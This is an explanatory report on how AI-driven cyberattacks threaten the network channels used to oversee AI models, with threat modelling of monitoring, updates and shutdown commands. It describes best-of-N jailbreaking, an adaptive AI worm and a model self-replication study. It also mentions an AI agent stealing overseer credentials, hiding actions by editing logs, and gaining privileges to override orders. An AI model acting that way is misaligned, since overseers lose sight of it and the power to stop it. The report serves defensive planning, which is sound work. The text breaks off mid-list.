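# Keeping AI oversight working when AI-driven attacks make networks unreliable

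## What AI oversight uses networks for

AI oversight means observing AI systems and those who run them, and intervening when something is wrong. Most of it is done remotely. A large AI model runs on specialised chips in data centres, and its users may be anywhere in the world. The people responsible for catching misuse or malfunction work elsewhere, at the company that built the model, in a customer's security department or at a government agency. They learn what the model is doing from data sent over computer networks, and they usually intervene by sending commands back the same way.

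*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps the data flows in human oversight as part of a security analysis. The AI system sends operating data to overseers, who send back interventions such as a shutdown command. Users submit complaints, and overseers report to management. The paper also takes two requirements for effective oversight from earlier work. "Epistemic access" means that the overseer knows enough about the system, and "causal power" is the ability to change what it does. A network failure can remove either one and leave the other, so an overseer may still see a problem but be unable to stop it.

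An oversight channel is a route by which oversight information or commands travel. Five of them matter here.

| Channel | What travels | From whom to whom | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Users' requests, the model's answers, and warnings from automated filters | The service running the model to safety staff at the developer or customer | Whether to block a request or close an account |
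| Telemetry | Automatic readings such as chip temperature, power use and errors | Machines in a data centre to their operator, often through the chip maker | Whether to repair or investigate a machine |
| Updates | New filters, new model versions, security fixes, orders to suspend | The developer to every place where the model runs | What the model can do from then on |
| Incident reports | Accounts of serious events | Developers or members of the public to a government body | Whether the authorities step in |
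| Compute verification | Evidence of where AI chips are and what they are used for | The party under a rule (the prover) to the party checking (the verifier) | Whether the verifier accepts that the prover is keeping the rule |

### One model's ordinary day

Claude Fable 5 is a convenient example because its developer, Anthropic, has published a fair amount about how it monitors and changes the model. Anthropic released this frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in June 2026 and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2.

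The fastest monitoring happens while a model is answering a user's question. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the request and the answer for signs of danger. If the question involves risky biology, the service sends it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other forms of monitoring, including checking a model's written reasoning for harmful plans.

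Many attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the filters. To catch such patterns, Anthropic keeps Fable's requests and answers for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, so that automated systems can analyse them together. Staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in some cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log that they cannot change records each access. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and checks an account's summaries together for signs of misuse, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). It may then issue a warning or close the account.

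Even so, the developer has only some of the relevant information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information used in this kind of monitoring into data on how firms integrate and use a model, data on how people use the applications built on it, and data on incidents and effects. Other companies initially hold much of the application data, and it has to be sent to a developer or regulator before they can use it.

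Where the logs are stored is also changing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative designed for banks and other regulated firms that disliked having a supplier hold their data. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic, and any warning goes straight to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says a phased introduction will start in autumn 2026. OpenAI is testing a design that goes further. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that only a narrowly defined safety signal reaches the company, and customers keep their guarantee that OpenAI retains no data. Both designs leave less data at the developer for a thief to find, but they make oversight depend more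 on each small signal. If a warning goes missing under a no-retention system, the developer presumably has no log to check.

Telemetry comes from the hardware that AI runs on. NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips used for AI, offers data-centre operators a service called Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each machine streams readings on power, temperature, utilisation and errors to a cloud service, which shows them on a dashboard and sends alerts. An operator might use it to notice a failing part, or a cluster that is busy when it should be idle. The program can only read data, and when NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that customers opt in and that its chips contain no kill switch. An operator who sees something alarming therefore has to use another system to act on it.

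Most interventions reach a model as updates. Some are minor, such as the retrained biology classifier Anthropic shipped on August 7, 2026, which in the company's own testing cut biology-related hand-offs to the weaker model, including needless ones, by about 85%. A server that missed this update would have kept turning away questions about lab results. In a more serious case, the US government placed export controls on Fable on June 12 of that year, after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of its filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for everyone, trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic also had to turn the model back on at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds offer it to their own customers, so a suspension or repair is complete only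 if it reaches those clouds too.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which takes reports through a web portal. Members of the public can also use the portal, and large developers use it to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts the 15 days from discovery,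 although an analysis from the California State Assembly counts them from the incident, so an attacker who hides an incident from the developer also delays the report. The European Union has a similar duty, and the Commission issued a form for it in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

Compute verification barely exists yet. It would let states check that others comply with any rules they agree on for AI, such as not deploying a powerful model widely before certain tests. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of large numbers of chips are real and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence: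 security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They say many of the technologies involved "have yet to be built or stress-tested". The nearest thing in commercial use is a modest opt-in service from NVIDIA. It can estimate a chip's location from the delay of signals between the chip and the company's servers, about as accurately as a website guesses a visitor's location, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

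Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that there is then no central point from which to watch the model's use and no way to recall it. The developer can still watch publicly hosted variants and exchange warnings with others, but even a perfectly reliable network would not make central monitoring or recall possible.

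### Data read, altered or missing

Security engineers classify harm to information as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For an overseer, this means an outsider reads the data, someone alters it, or it never arrives.

False oversight data can be worse than leaked or missing data because it misleads the operator. If an outsider copies the stream of warnings from Fable's classifiers, customers lose privacy and the outsider learns which phrasings set off the filters, but the overseer still has correct information. If the daily integrity check from one chip fails to arrive, the operator can see that it is missing and take the machine out of service or send a technician to look. But if an attacker has tampered with the chip's software and changes the result in transit from "fail" to "pass", the operator wrongly trusts the chip and doesn't investigate. An attacker can also change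 "pass" to "fail" for healthy machines until the operator shuts them down.

A gap in data is a warning only where someone expects data. Chip readings arrive constantly, so their absence stands out, whereas silence from a portal for rare emergencies looks like a sign that nothing is wrong. A missing command can be a disaster in itself, because an attacker who floods the overseers' network can stop a shutdown order from getting out.

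Eavesdropping can also lead to impersonation. Ditz and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts an overseer's login details on a poorly secured remote connection. The attacker can then use those details to give orders in the overseer's name.

### Compromise, outage and fragmentation

A dashboard can go blank for different reasons. Compromise means that an attacker has gained the power to read, alter or block what passes through a system. An accidental outage involves no attacker and has a cause such as a cut cable or a botched configuration. Fragmentation is the splitting of a network into parts that cannot, or are not allowed to, exchange data freely. It can be deliberate, as when a government or an operator disconnects a region or a facility to contain an attack.

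After an outage, it makes sense to switch to a spare route, restore the line and collect the delayed data, which are still reliable. Those steps can make matters worse after a compromise, because restoring the line restores the attacker's access and the delayed records may be forged. Staff instead need to doubt everything received since the break-in, replace keys and passwords, and confirm important orders over an out-of-band channel, which is one that does not depend on the suspect network.

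Fragmentation may leave nothing to repair, because the equipment can be working while a rule forbids the exchange. A workaround may then be illegal or defeat the purpose of the disconnection. If the split lasts, people on each side need enough evidence and authority to continue oversight on their own. The June suspension of Fable 5 is a small example, although it restricted users rather than network connections. The US order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, and Anthropic cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

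### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

Engineers have good tools against altered data, and these tools work together. For example, an inspector may want to know whether a chip is running the approved version of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

The chip maker first puts the approved file through a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces a fingerprint usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same fingerprint as the original. The inspector can check any copy by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with the chip maker's. But anyone who can swap the file on its way to the inspector can probably swap the fingerprint too.

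A digital signature lets an inspector detect a doctored file. The maker combines the file's hash with a secret key to produce a mark that anyone can check using a matching public key. An attacker without the secret key cannot make a valid mark for a doctored file. The inspector still has to know that the public key is the maker's. A certificate ties the key to the maker's name and is signed by someone the inspector already trusts.

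Attestation checks the state of a running machine. In NVIDIA's version, software on the machine obtains measurements of the chip's state, the chip signs them with a key it holds, and certificates link that key to NVIDIA. Every day or on demand, a remote service compares the measurements with reference values recorded when the firmware was built and returns a pass or a fail. Such systems generally include a fresh random number in each request so that nobody can replay an earlier valid response.

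A signature shows who signed the data and that the data have not changed since. It does not show that a reading was true when it was signed, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything. A chip whose firmware passes its check may still be running a job that is not permitted. Neither signatures nor firmware checks keep data private, which requires encryption, or ensure that data are delivered. A chip that cannot reach NVIDIA's service gets no new result, even if it has not been tampered with.

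### How unreliable networks may become

Ordinary security practice may be enough to keep these channels working. The best recent support for that view comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but found that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the attackers' tools gave them no capability they could not already get. However, organisations that neglect basic security now have less margin for error.

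The same agency has also sounded more worried. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and in December its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said the progress of frontier models was changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". These positions are reasonably consistent. Old weaknesses become more dangerous when attackers find them faster, and the November announcement urges investment in resilience as the remedy. This supports spending on maintenance but is rather weak evidence that networks will become unusable.

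But the NCSC is addressing organisations that defend their own networks against outsiders, and overseers are not always in that position. A verifier may depend on a network owned by the prover, the party it is checking, and patching that network does not protect the verifier from the prover. A regulator waiting for an incident report relies on the developer's systems as well as its own. If a government orders a disconnection, good security on either side will not get the data through.

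## Decide how severe a network failure to plan for

Anyone who wants oversight to continue through a network failure has to decide early how severe a failure to plan for. Preparing for one hacked company is fairly cheap, but preparing for weeks without a connection requires on-site staff and equipment that may never be used. The attacks of autumn 2026 give good reason to plan for a breach at one organisation, and reasonable grounds to plan for simultaneous breaches at many. The case for planning for a long loss of connection rests mostly on forecasts, but some overseers should still prepare for one.

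### What investigators have seen

Most of the recent warnings concern what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use a language model to direct an intrusion. The model looks for a weakness, tries an attack, reads the result and chooses the next step, with little human help. These frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its systems.

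The best known of these tools is ARTEX. Its developer put it online for free in July 2026 and took it down on October 8 after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copies. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that by early November researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. ARTEX contains no AI model, so its users connect one, most often a cheap Chinese model from the DeepSeek Flash family.

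The FBI alert, issued on November 13, describes attacks since at least August on banks, governments, energy companies, chip makers and telecoms firms, among others. Some attackers went from picking a target to privileged access (roughly an administrator's control) in under three hours. But the alert takes much of this from outside researchers, and one of its figures is uncertain. In the original wording, a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup "enabled access" to more than 2,250 accounts further down the supply chain. In the November 19 version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the breach led only to attempted sign-ins. The second wording is safer to rely on, because most of those attempts may have failed.

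A second announcement, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on December 5. (A presidential order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI drew on its own investigations and victims' reports to describe how to recognise the attacks. It says the automated campaigns have been under way since at least October and have reached several critical infrastructure sectors, and it treats ARTEX as one example of a wider shift. According to CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks*, the FBI named no victim agency and blamed no country. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much damage the campaigns did.

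The NCSC's account is based on incidents reported by British organisations. Some caused downtime on internet-facing services, and others gave the attacker a foothold for later use. The agency named five frameworks besides ARTEX, which was reportedly also behind an attack on the European Commission. The frameworks search exhaustively and adapt immediately when something fails, but Martin reports that the NCSC also finds them noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier one.

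Italy's national incident response team gives a less reassuring account. In cases it observed first-hand, AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours, and each action looked like normal traffic. Only the context, such as where requests came from and how fast they arrived, revealed the attack. The two accounts are compatible because thousands of ordinary-looking requests are noisy to a defender who counts them, even if inspecting each one separately reveals nothing.

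The clearest count comes from Switzerland, where the head of the cybersecurity agency said in late November that the country had five confirmed attacks by AI agents and that four had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, and the attackers got into two of those without causing major disruption. Victims came forward voluntarily, and a company that repelled an attack without noticing it had nothing to report, so these figures don't establish an 80% success rate. The agency also said that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, though this doesn't measure the number of attacks.

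Microsoft has given the most detailed account of a single intrusion, at an internet service provider it did not name. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker entered through a web application and was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes the attacker had planted remote-control programs on three more servers. When those servers could not connect directly outside the network, the attacker built a relay through another internal server within minutes.

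Microsoft tied the operation to AI because a server that the hacked machines contacted was running the control panel of CyberStrikeAI, another penetration-testing tool. It could not tell how the human operator and the AI divided the work. It also saw similar habits in seven more intrusions, including at a government body and a national rail operator, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026).

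Oversight is much slower than this kind of attack. An intruder who needs only minutes can read or change a lot before a daily chip check or California's 15-day reporting deadline prompts anyone to look.

### A worm that runs on captured machines

In all of these attacks, a person chose the targets and paid for a server. A laboratory study has tested what happens without a person involved.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Anyone can download the model, and it fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip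 that runs most AI. The worm runs the model on machines it has captured, so no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account.

The researchers released the worm from one machine into a sealed-off imitation of a company network, made up of 33 virtual machines. These included Linux and Windows systems and small connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, with nobody steering, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half of them. (The paper also says that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified.)

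The worm succeeded in only 44% of its individual attempts to take over a machine, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. New copies made up for the low success rate by retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. Three of the test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the public advisories, the worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

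The test network was very easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine, installed no antivirus software or active firewall, and let every machine reach every other. They also ran the language model on a shared pool of GPUs, which may have let the worm spread faster than it would in a real attack. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its own model on a captured GPU machine and succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

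The worm was also weaker than a criminal's version would be, because the team gave it no means of hiding and used a small model from 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a better model might matter. It tested whether models could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an AI system there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts. Its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% when the task was to copy the weights of Qwen, a freely available model.

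For planning purposes, the worm belongs with breaches of a single organisation. It spread through one undivided network over several days, and the experiment did not test whether it could cross from one company to another. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small zones, which would limit how many machines the worm could reach from each one it captured. AI operators should probably worry more than most organisations, because the worm needs GPUs to run its model and an AI data centre has thousands of GPU hosts. The test network had only five machines standing in for such hosts.

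### How far good practice goes

The main argument against planning for a severe failure is the NCSC's finding that good practice would prevent nearly all of what it has seen. The old weaknesses on its list are mundane: passwords left in shared code, badly configured cloud systems, missing logins, and flaws in the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Microsoft also called most of the techniques used at the internet provider familiar. An organisation that fixes these weaknesses should be much safer, and fixing them costs less than preparing for a blackout.

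But an overseer also relies on other organisations' security, and the risk of a breach grows with the number of organisations. As an invented example, suppose an oversight arrangement relies on ten organisations, counting developers, cloud companies, data-centre operators and agencies, each with a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Halving the risk at every organisation lowers that to about 22%, which is a worthwhile improvement but still means a breach every four or five years on average.

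On the same assumptions, the chance that all ten suffer a breach in the same year is about one in ten trillion. That figure does not hold if the ten share a login service or a backup company. If the shared supplier has a 2% chance of a breach that exposes all its customers, the chance of losing all ten together is about 2%. Good practice at each of the ten does little to reduce this risk, because the weak point is at the supplier. Microsoft (2026) similarly warns in its annual Digital Defense Report that threats increasingly move through trusted links between organisations and can travel far beyond the point of entry.

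AI also helps defenders. The same report describes it as speeding up both offence and defence, and a company can use it to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. For now, though, the people best placed to judge think attackers gain more. Microsoft said in October that attackers had taken the advantage (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's post *One does not simply defend agentically* acknowledges that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers but says they can still do a lot with it.

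Part of the reason is presumably that an attacker's agent can fail a thousand times and lose nothing, whereas a defender's agent causes an outage if it wrongly isolates a server. The FBI now recommends isolating affected systems and cancelling stolen credentials automatically. Both measures are sensible against an intruder who moves in minutes, but they also mean that a security tool could cut off a log collector, or cancel the key that an overseer uses to send commands, before any human has considered the effect on oversight.

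Attackers may also move beyond known weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes work, publicised by the NCSC on December 1, in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, even though the institute had planted no flaw in it. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. An exercise is easier to arrange than a real attack, and the autumn's incidents still involved known weaknesses. But "nearly everything can be prevented" describes the attacks so far, and a plan also has to work against future ones.

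### Three levels

The three levels below range from what attackers have already done to what forecasters fear. The durations are planning assumptions and not measurements.

| Level | Trigger | Duration to assume | Channels at risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One organisation breached | Signs of an intruder with administrator access at a developer, customer, data-centre operator or regulator | One week | Those that pass through that organisation | Observed |
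| 2. Many organisations breached through shared software | A shared supplier reports a breach, or attackers begin to exploit a flaw in widely used software | Three weeks | Potentially all five, and updates above all | Observed, though the scale of AI-driven cases is uncertain |
| 3. Wide-area connection lost | A telecoms failure, an attack across several sectors, or an order to disconnect | Three days without contact, then up to three weeks of unreliable service | Everything that crosses the break | Scenario |

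At level 1, suspicion should be enough to trigger the response, since an attacker who needs 13 minutes will usually be finished before anyone has proof. Staff would use the week to find out what the intruder touched and to replace keys and passwords. They may also need to take many machines offline together, because cleaning them one at a time may not work. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies of their worm could recapture a cleaned machine.

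Which channels are affected depends on who is attacked. A breach at a developer threatens monitoring and updates, and it casts doubt on any incident report the developer sends. A breach at a data-centre operator mainly disrupts telemetry and compute verification. If a regulator is breached, incident reports may arrive safely and then leak or disappear.

Level 2 failures have happened without AI. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and NotPetya alone did more than $10 billion of damage. The evidence from AI-driven attacks is weaker. In the ConnectWise case, attackers used one supplier to try to reach thousands of its customers, though the figure is disputed. Italy's response team saw many systems compromised within hours, but those systems may not have shared a supplier. Still, both cases suggest that AI-driven attacks could cause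 Level 2 failures. An attack through a shared supplier would do more harm if the supplier stores backups, because customers would need those backups to recover.

New triggers are likely to come often. The NCSC expects a surge of urgent software updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Attackers can also use each update to work out where to look on machines that do not have it yet. The three-week period is longer than at level 1 because the victims all wait for the same fix and compete for the same specialists. The update channel is the biggest worry because staff need it to deliver the repair when they have most reason to distrust it.

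No public account shows AI-driven attackers causing a level 3 failure. In June, however, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, 2026). In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Pacifici, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure has a two-year timeframe.

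Those forecasts are about attackers getting into important systems, not about the internet going down. The closest to a forecast of lost connection comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says that an AI-enabled attack on several sectors would probably degrade digital communications, but it leaves open how likely such an attack is. It advises the US government to plan a physical operations centre where officials from federal agencies, the military, the intelligence services and state and local governments can work face to face.

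There are reasons to think it fairly unlikely. AI is making attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Criminals who want money or data have little to gain from disabling the network they use to get them. The remaining causes are hostile states and accidents, neither of which is new. In the case Microsoft described, the attacker at the internet provider went after subscriber data. The attacker also tested a home-made tool for managing network equipment, but only against a simulated reply. That test may show an interest in the provider's equipment. Officials attributed most of the November outages at American companies and agencies to technical faults.

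Even so, level 3 can happen without an AI-driven attack. A deliberate disconnection would affect oversight in much the same way. Remote telemetry, updates, incident reports and any verification that depends on a distant server all stop when the connection is cut. Monitoring can continue where the model and its filters run at the same site, although few users may still be able to reach the model.

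Most developers and regulators should design for level 2 and make a few preparations for level 3, such as printed contact lists, a way to communicate without the internet, and on-site staff who know which decisions they may make alone. Designing only for level 1 would leave out failures at shared suppliers, where an organisation's own good practice helps least. On present evidence, full preparation for level 3 is hard to justify for an organisation that would lose little by shutting down its systems for a week.

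A body that verifies an international agreement should treat level 3 as an ordinary working condition, whatever the odds of a wider internet failure, because the prover may control the connection and can break it on purpose, perhaps blaming a cyberattack. Other overseers should move towards the same standard if an AI-driven attack interrupts traffic at a telecoms operator, or if a worm like the one from Toronto appears outside a laboratory.

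## Map the connections and find their shared points of failure

An attack can disable all five oversight channels instead of one if they share something that nobody thinks of as part of oversight, such as a login page. An organisation planning for a level 2 failure should map its oversight arrangement before it pays for backups, because two backups that rely on the same login page may be little better than one.

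Security engineers call this work threat modelling. They diagram the system, work out what an attacker could do to each part, choose defences and then check for anything they missed. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, apply the method to the people and tools that oversee an AI system.

### Draw the data flows and mark where trust changes

Engineers usually start with a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of element in such a diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In an oversight arrangement, users and company management are external entities, the AI system and the dashboards are processes, the logs sit in a data store, and the data flows are arrows showing what travels between them. Ditz and colleagues draw the overseers as a process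 too, because they act on the data they receive.

Dashed lines then mark trust boundaries, where data pass between parties with different rights. Ditz and colleagues draw five. One separates users from the AI system, and another separates users from the overseers. The other three separate the overseers from the AI system, from their management, and from an outside board that issues guidelines. At each boundary, the engineer has to ask how the receiver knows that a message is genuine. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, find that many of the weak points in 5G and later mobile networks also cluster at the interfaces between parts of the network.

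The published diagram needs a data store and AI agents added before anyone uses it on a real system. The paper was abstract enough not to need a data store, but a real system keeps logs, and an attacker will want to edit them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a training exercise on a fictional health-records platform in which students number every element and draw a trust boundary between the agent and each tool it can call. The numbers let a developer and a cloud company confirm that they are talking about the same server.

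### What the overseers need

The drawing shows what an attacker could reach. To judge whether that matters, the engineer also needs to know what overseers require to do their job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only if they have epistemic access (the knowledge to intervene), causal power (the means to intervene), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Someone under threat lacks self-control, as does someone whose job is so dull that their attention drifts.

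Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the overseer influence. A network failure can turn a working button into a pseudo-option, and the overseer may not find out until they press it.

Ditz and colleagues treat these four conditions as assets to protect, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is useful because a system with strong encryption and reliable servers could pass an ordinary security review even if one of its reviewers had taken a bribe and another had no authority to stop anything.

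### Six kinds of threat

To find threats, the paper uses STRIDE, a checklist from 1999 whose name is made up of the initials of six types of attack.

**Spoofing** means acting under someone else's identity, usually with stolen login details. The thief may be an outsider, but Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI agent that finds an overseer's credentials through a poorly secured tool and uses them to bypass oversight. They class this as a loss of self-control, because the system records the intruder's actions as the overseer's. That label is slightly odd, since the overseer can still decide freely even though the system can no longer distinguish their decisions from the intruder's.

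**Tampering** means changing data or software, for example by poisoning a model's training data or hiding instructions in the text it reads. The paper says this threatens epistemic access, because overseers no longer understand how the model behaves. It marks every data flow as open to tampering but does not list causal power among the assets at risk. This seems to be an omission, because shutdown orders travel along one of those flows, and an attacker who alters an order in transit takes away the overseers' power to stop the model.

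**Repudiation** covers forbidden actions in a system that cannot show who took them. An overseer who lacks fitting intentions because of a bribe, or self-control because of a threat, could approve something dangerous and then edit the record. An AI system with permission to change its own logs could also hide its actions, which is one reason to keep protected logs where it cannot change them.

**Information disclosure** means that someone reads data they should not see. By itself it leaves all four conditions intact.

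**Denial of service** means blocking legitimate users, often by flooding a server with requests. If an attacker does this to the overseers' software, they lose epistemic access. If they work remotely and the attacker floods the overseers' network, they also lose causal power.

**Elevation of privilege** means gaining more rights than the system's owner intended. An AI system that acquires rights similar to its overseers' could override their orders, removing their causal power over it.

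Ditz and colleagues reasoned about an abstract system rather than attacking a real one. Their longer example works through one threat of each type for an AI tool that helps eye doctors read retinal scans. They did not estimate how likely or damaging each attack would be, or measure whether the defences they recommend, such as staff training and intrusion detection, work for oversight. Their list also starts from an attacker's aims, so anyone using it has to add accidents.

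*ASTRIDE* (2025) argues that STRIDE is poorly suited to attacks on AI agents and offers an extended version with an automated tool. But the paper is promoting its own alternative, and Ditz's group fit the agent that steals credentials into STRIDE's existing categories. A team that uses plain STRIDE should still go through its agents separately.

### Example: a monitoring team in another city

Suppose a developer runs a model in a data centre and has a monitoring team in another city. Filters beside the model send warnings to dashboards that the team reads and a cloud company hosts. When something looks wrong, the team uses a separate control page to suspend an account or the whole model. The table shows how each threat would affect the team's ability to monitor the model and to stop it.

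| Threat | What happens | Sight of the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder signs in as a team member and cancels the team's orders | Kept | Lost while the intruder can keep cancelling |
| Tampering with warnings | "Danger" becomes "normal" on the way to the dashboard | Lost, and the team does not notice | Kept, but nobody uses it |
| Tampering with commands | "Suspend" becomes a harmless request | Kept | Lost |
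| Repudiation | Someone deletes the record of a forbidden action | Lost for past events | Kept |
| Information disclosure | An outsider copies the warnings | Kept | Kept |
| Denial of service on the dashboards | The screens stop updating | Lost | Kept |
| Denial of service on the team's office | The office loses its connection | Lost | Lost |
| Elevation of privilege | The model or an intruder gains the team's level of rights | Kept at first | Lost |

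A team that can no longer monitor the model can still suspend it as a precaution, if its rules allow suspension without evidence. A team that can monitor the model but not control it needs someone at the data centre who will answer the phone and has the authority to shut the model down. These remedies cost little, but the developer has to arrange them in advance.

Flooding the office connection is the most worrying attack because it is a crude method that removes both abilities and leaves the model unaffected. In the eye-clinic example, the retinal scanner can keep working when the clinic's network is down, so doctors could still examine emergency patients, but without effective oversight. Similarly, a data centre's users may notice nothing while the people responsible for watching the model have lost contact with it.

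### Components that channels share

A data-flow diagram shows where data go, but it can leave out things each step needs to work. In the example, no warning passes through the login service, yet the team can't read a warning or send an order without signing in. The engineer should therefore list what each channel needs, compare the lists, and mark anything that appears on more than one. Six components are worth checking in almost any arrangement.

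**Login service.** On November 18, 2025, a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its control dashboard mostly kept working, but most users couldn't log in because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Customers already signed in to Access, Cloudflare's service for controlling entry to company applications, stayed signed in.

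**Cloud provider.** Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a worse failure a month earlier. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a timing bug that left one database service in Virginia without an address. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but so many other services used the database that problems continued into the next afternoon. For part of that time, customers had trouble signing in, starting new servers or opening a support case, while servers that were already running kept working. In a failure like this, a model on a running server could keep answering users while the staff overseeing it struggled to reach its controls.

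Using a second region would not always have helped. Some customers had trouble signing in to regions outside Virginia. A defect in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, prevented customers in every region who used AWS's central accounts from running queries for about an hour and a half, but those with local accounts were unaffected. An emergency account that does not depend on the central service is an easy precaution, though it needs careful guarding because an intruder would want it too.

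**Domain names.** The domain name system translates names, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses that computers use. The AWS failure began with an empty record in this system. Two channels that run on different machines can still fail together if the same company publishes both their addresses.

**Certificate issuers.** When browsers and servers stop trusting an issuer, every certificate beneath it can stop working on the same day. According to a November 2026 headline shown beside iTnews' *Microsoft users caught up in global M365 outage*, trouble at the issuer eMudhra had spread to eight more certificate authorities, and Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

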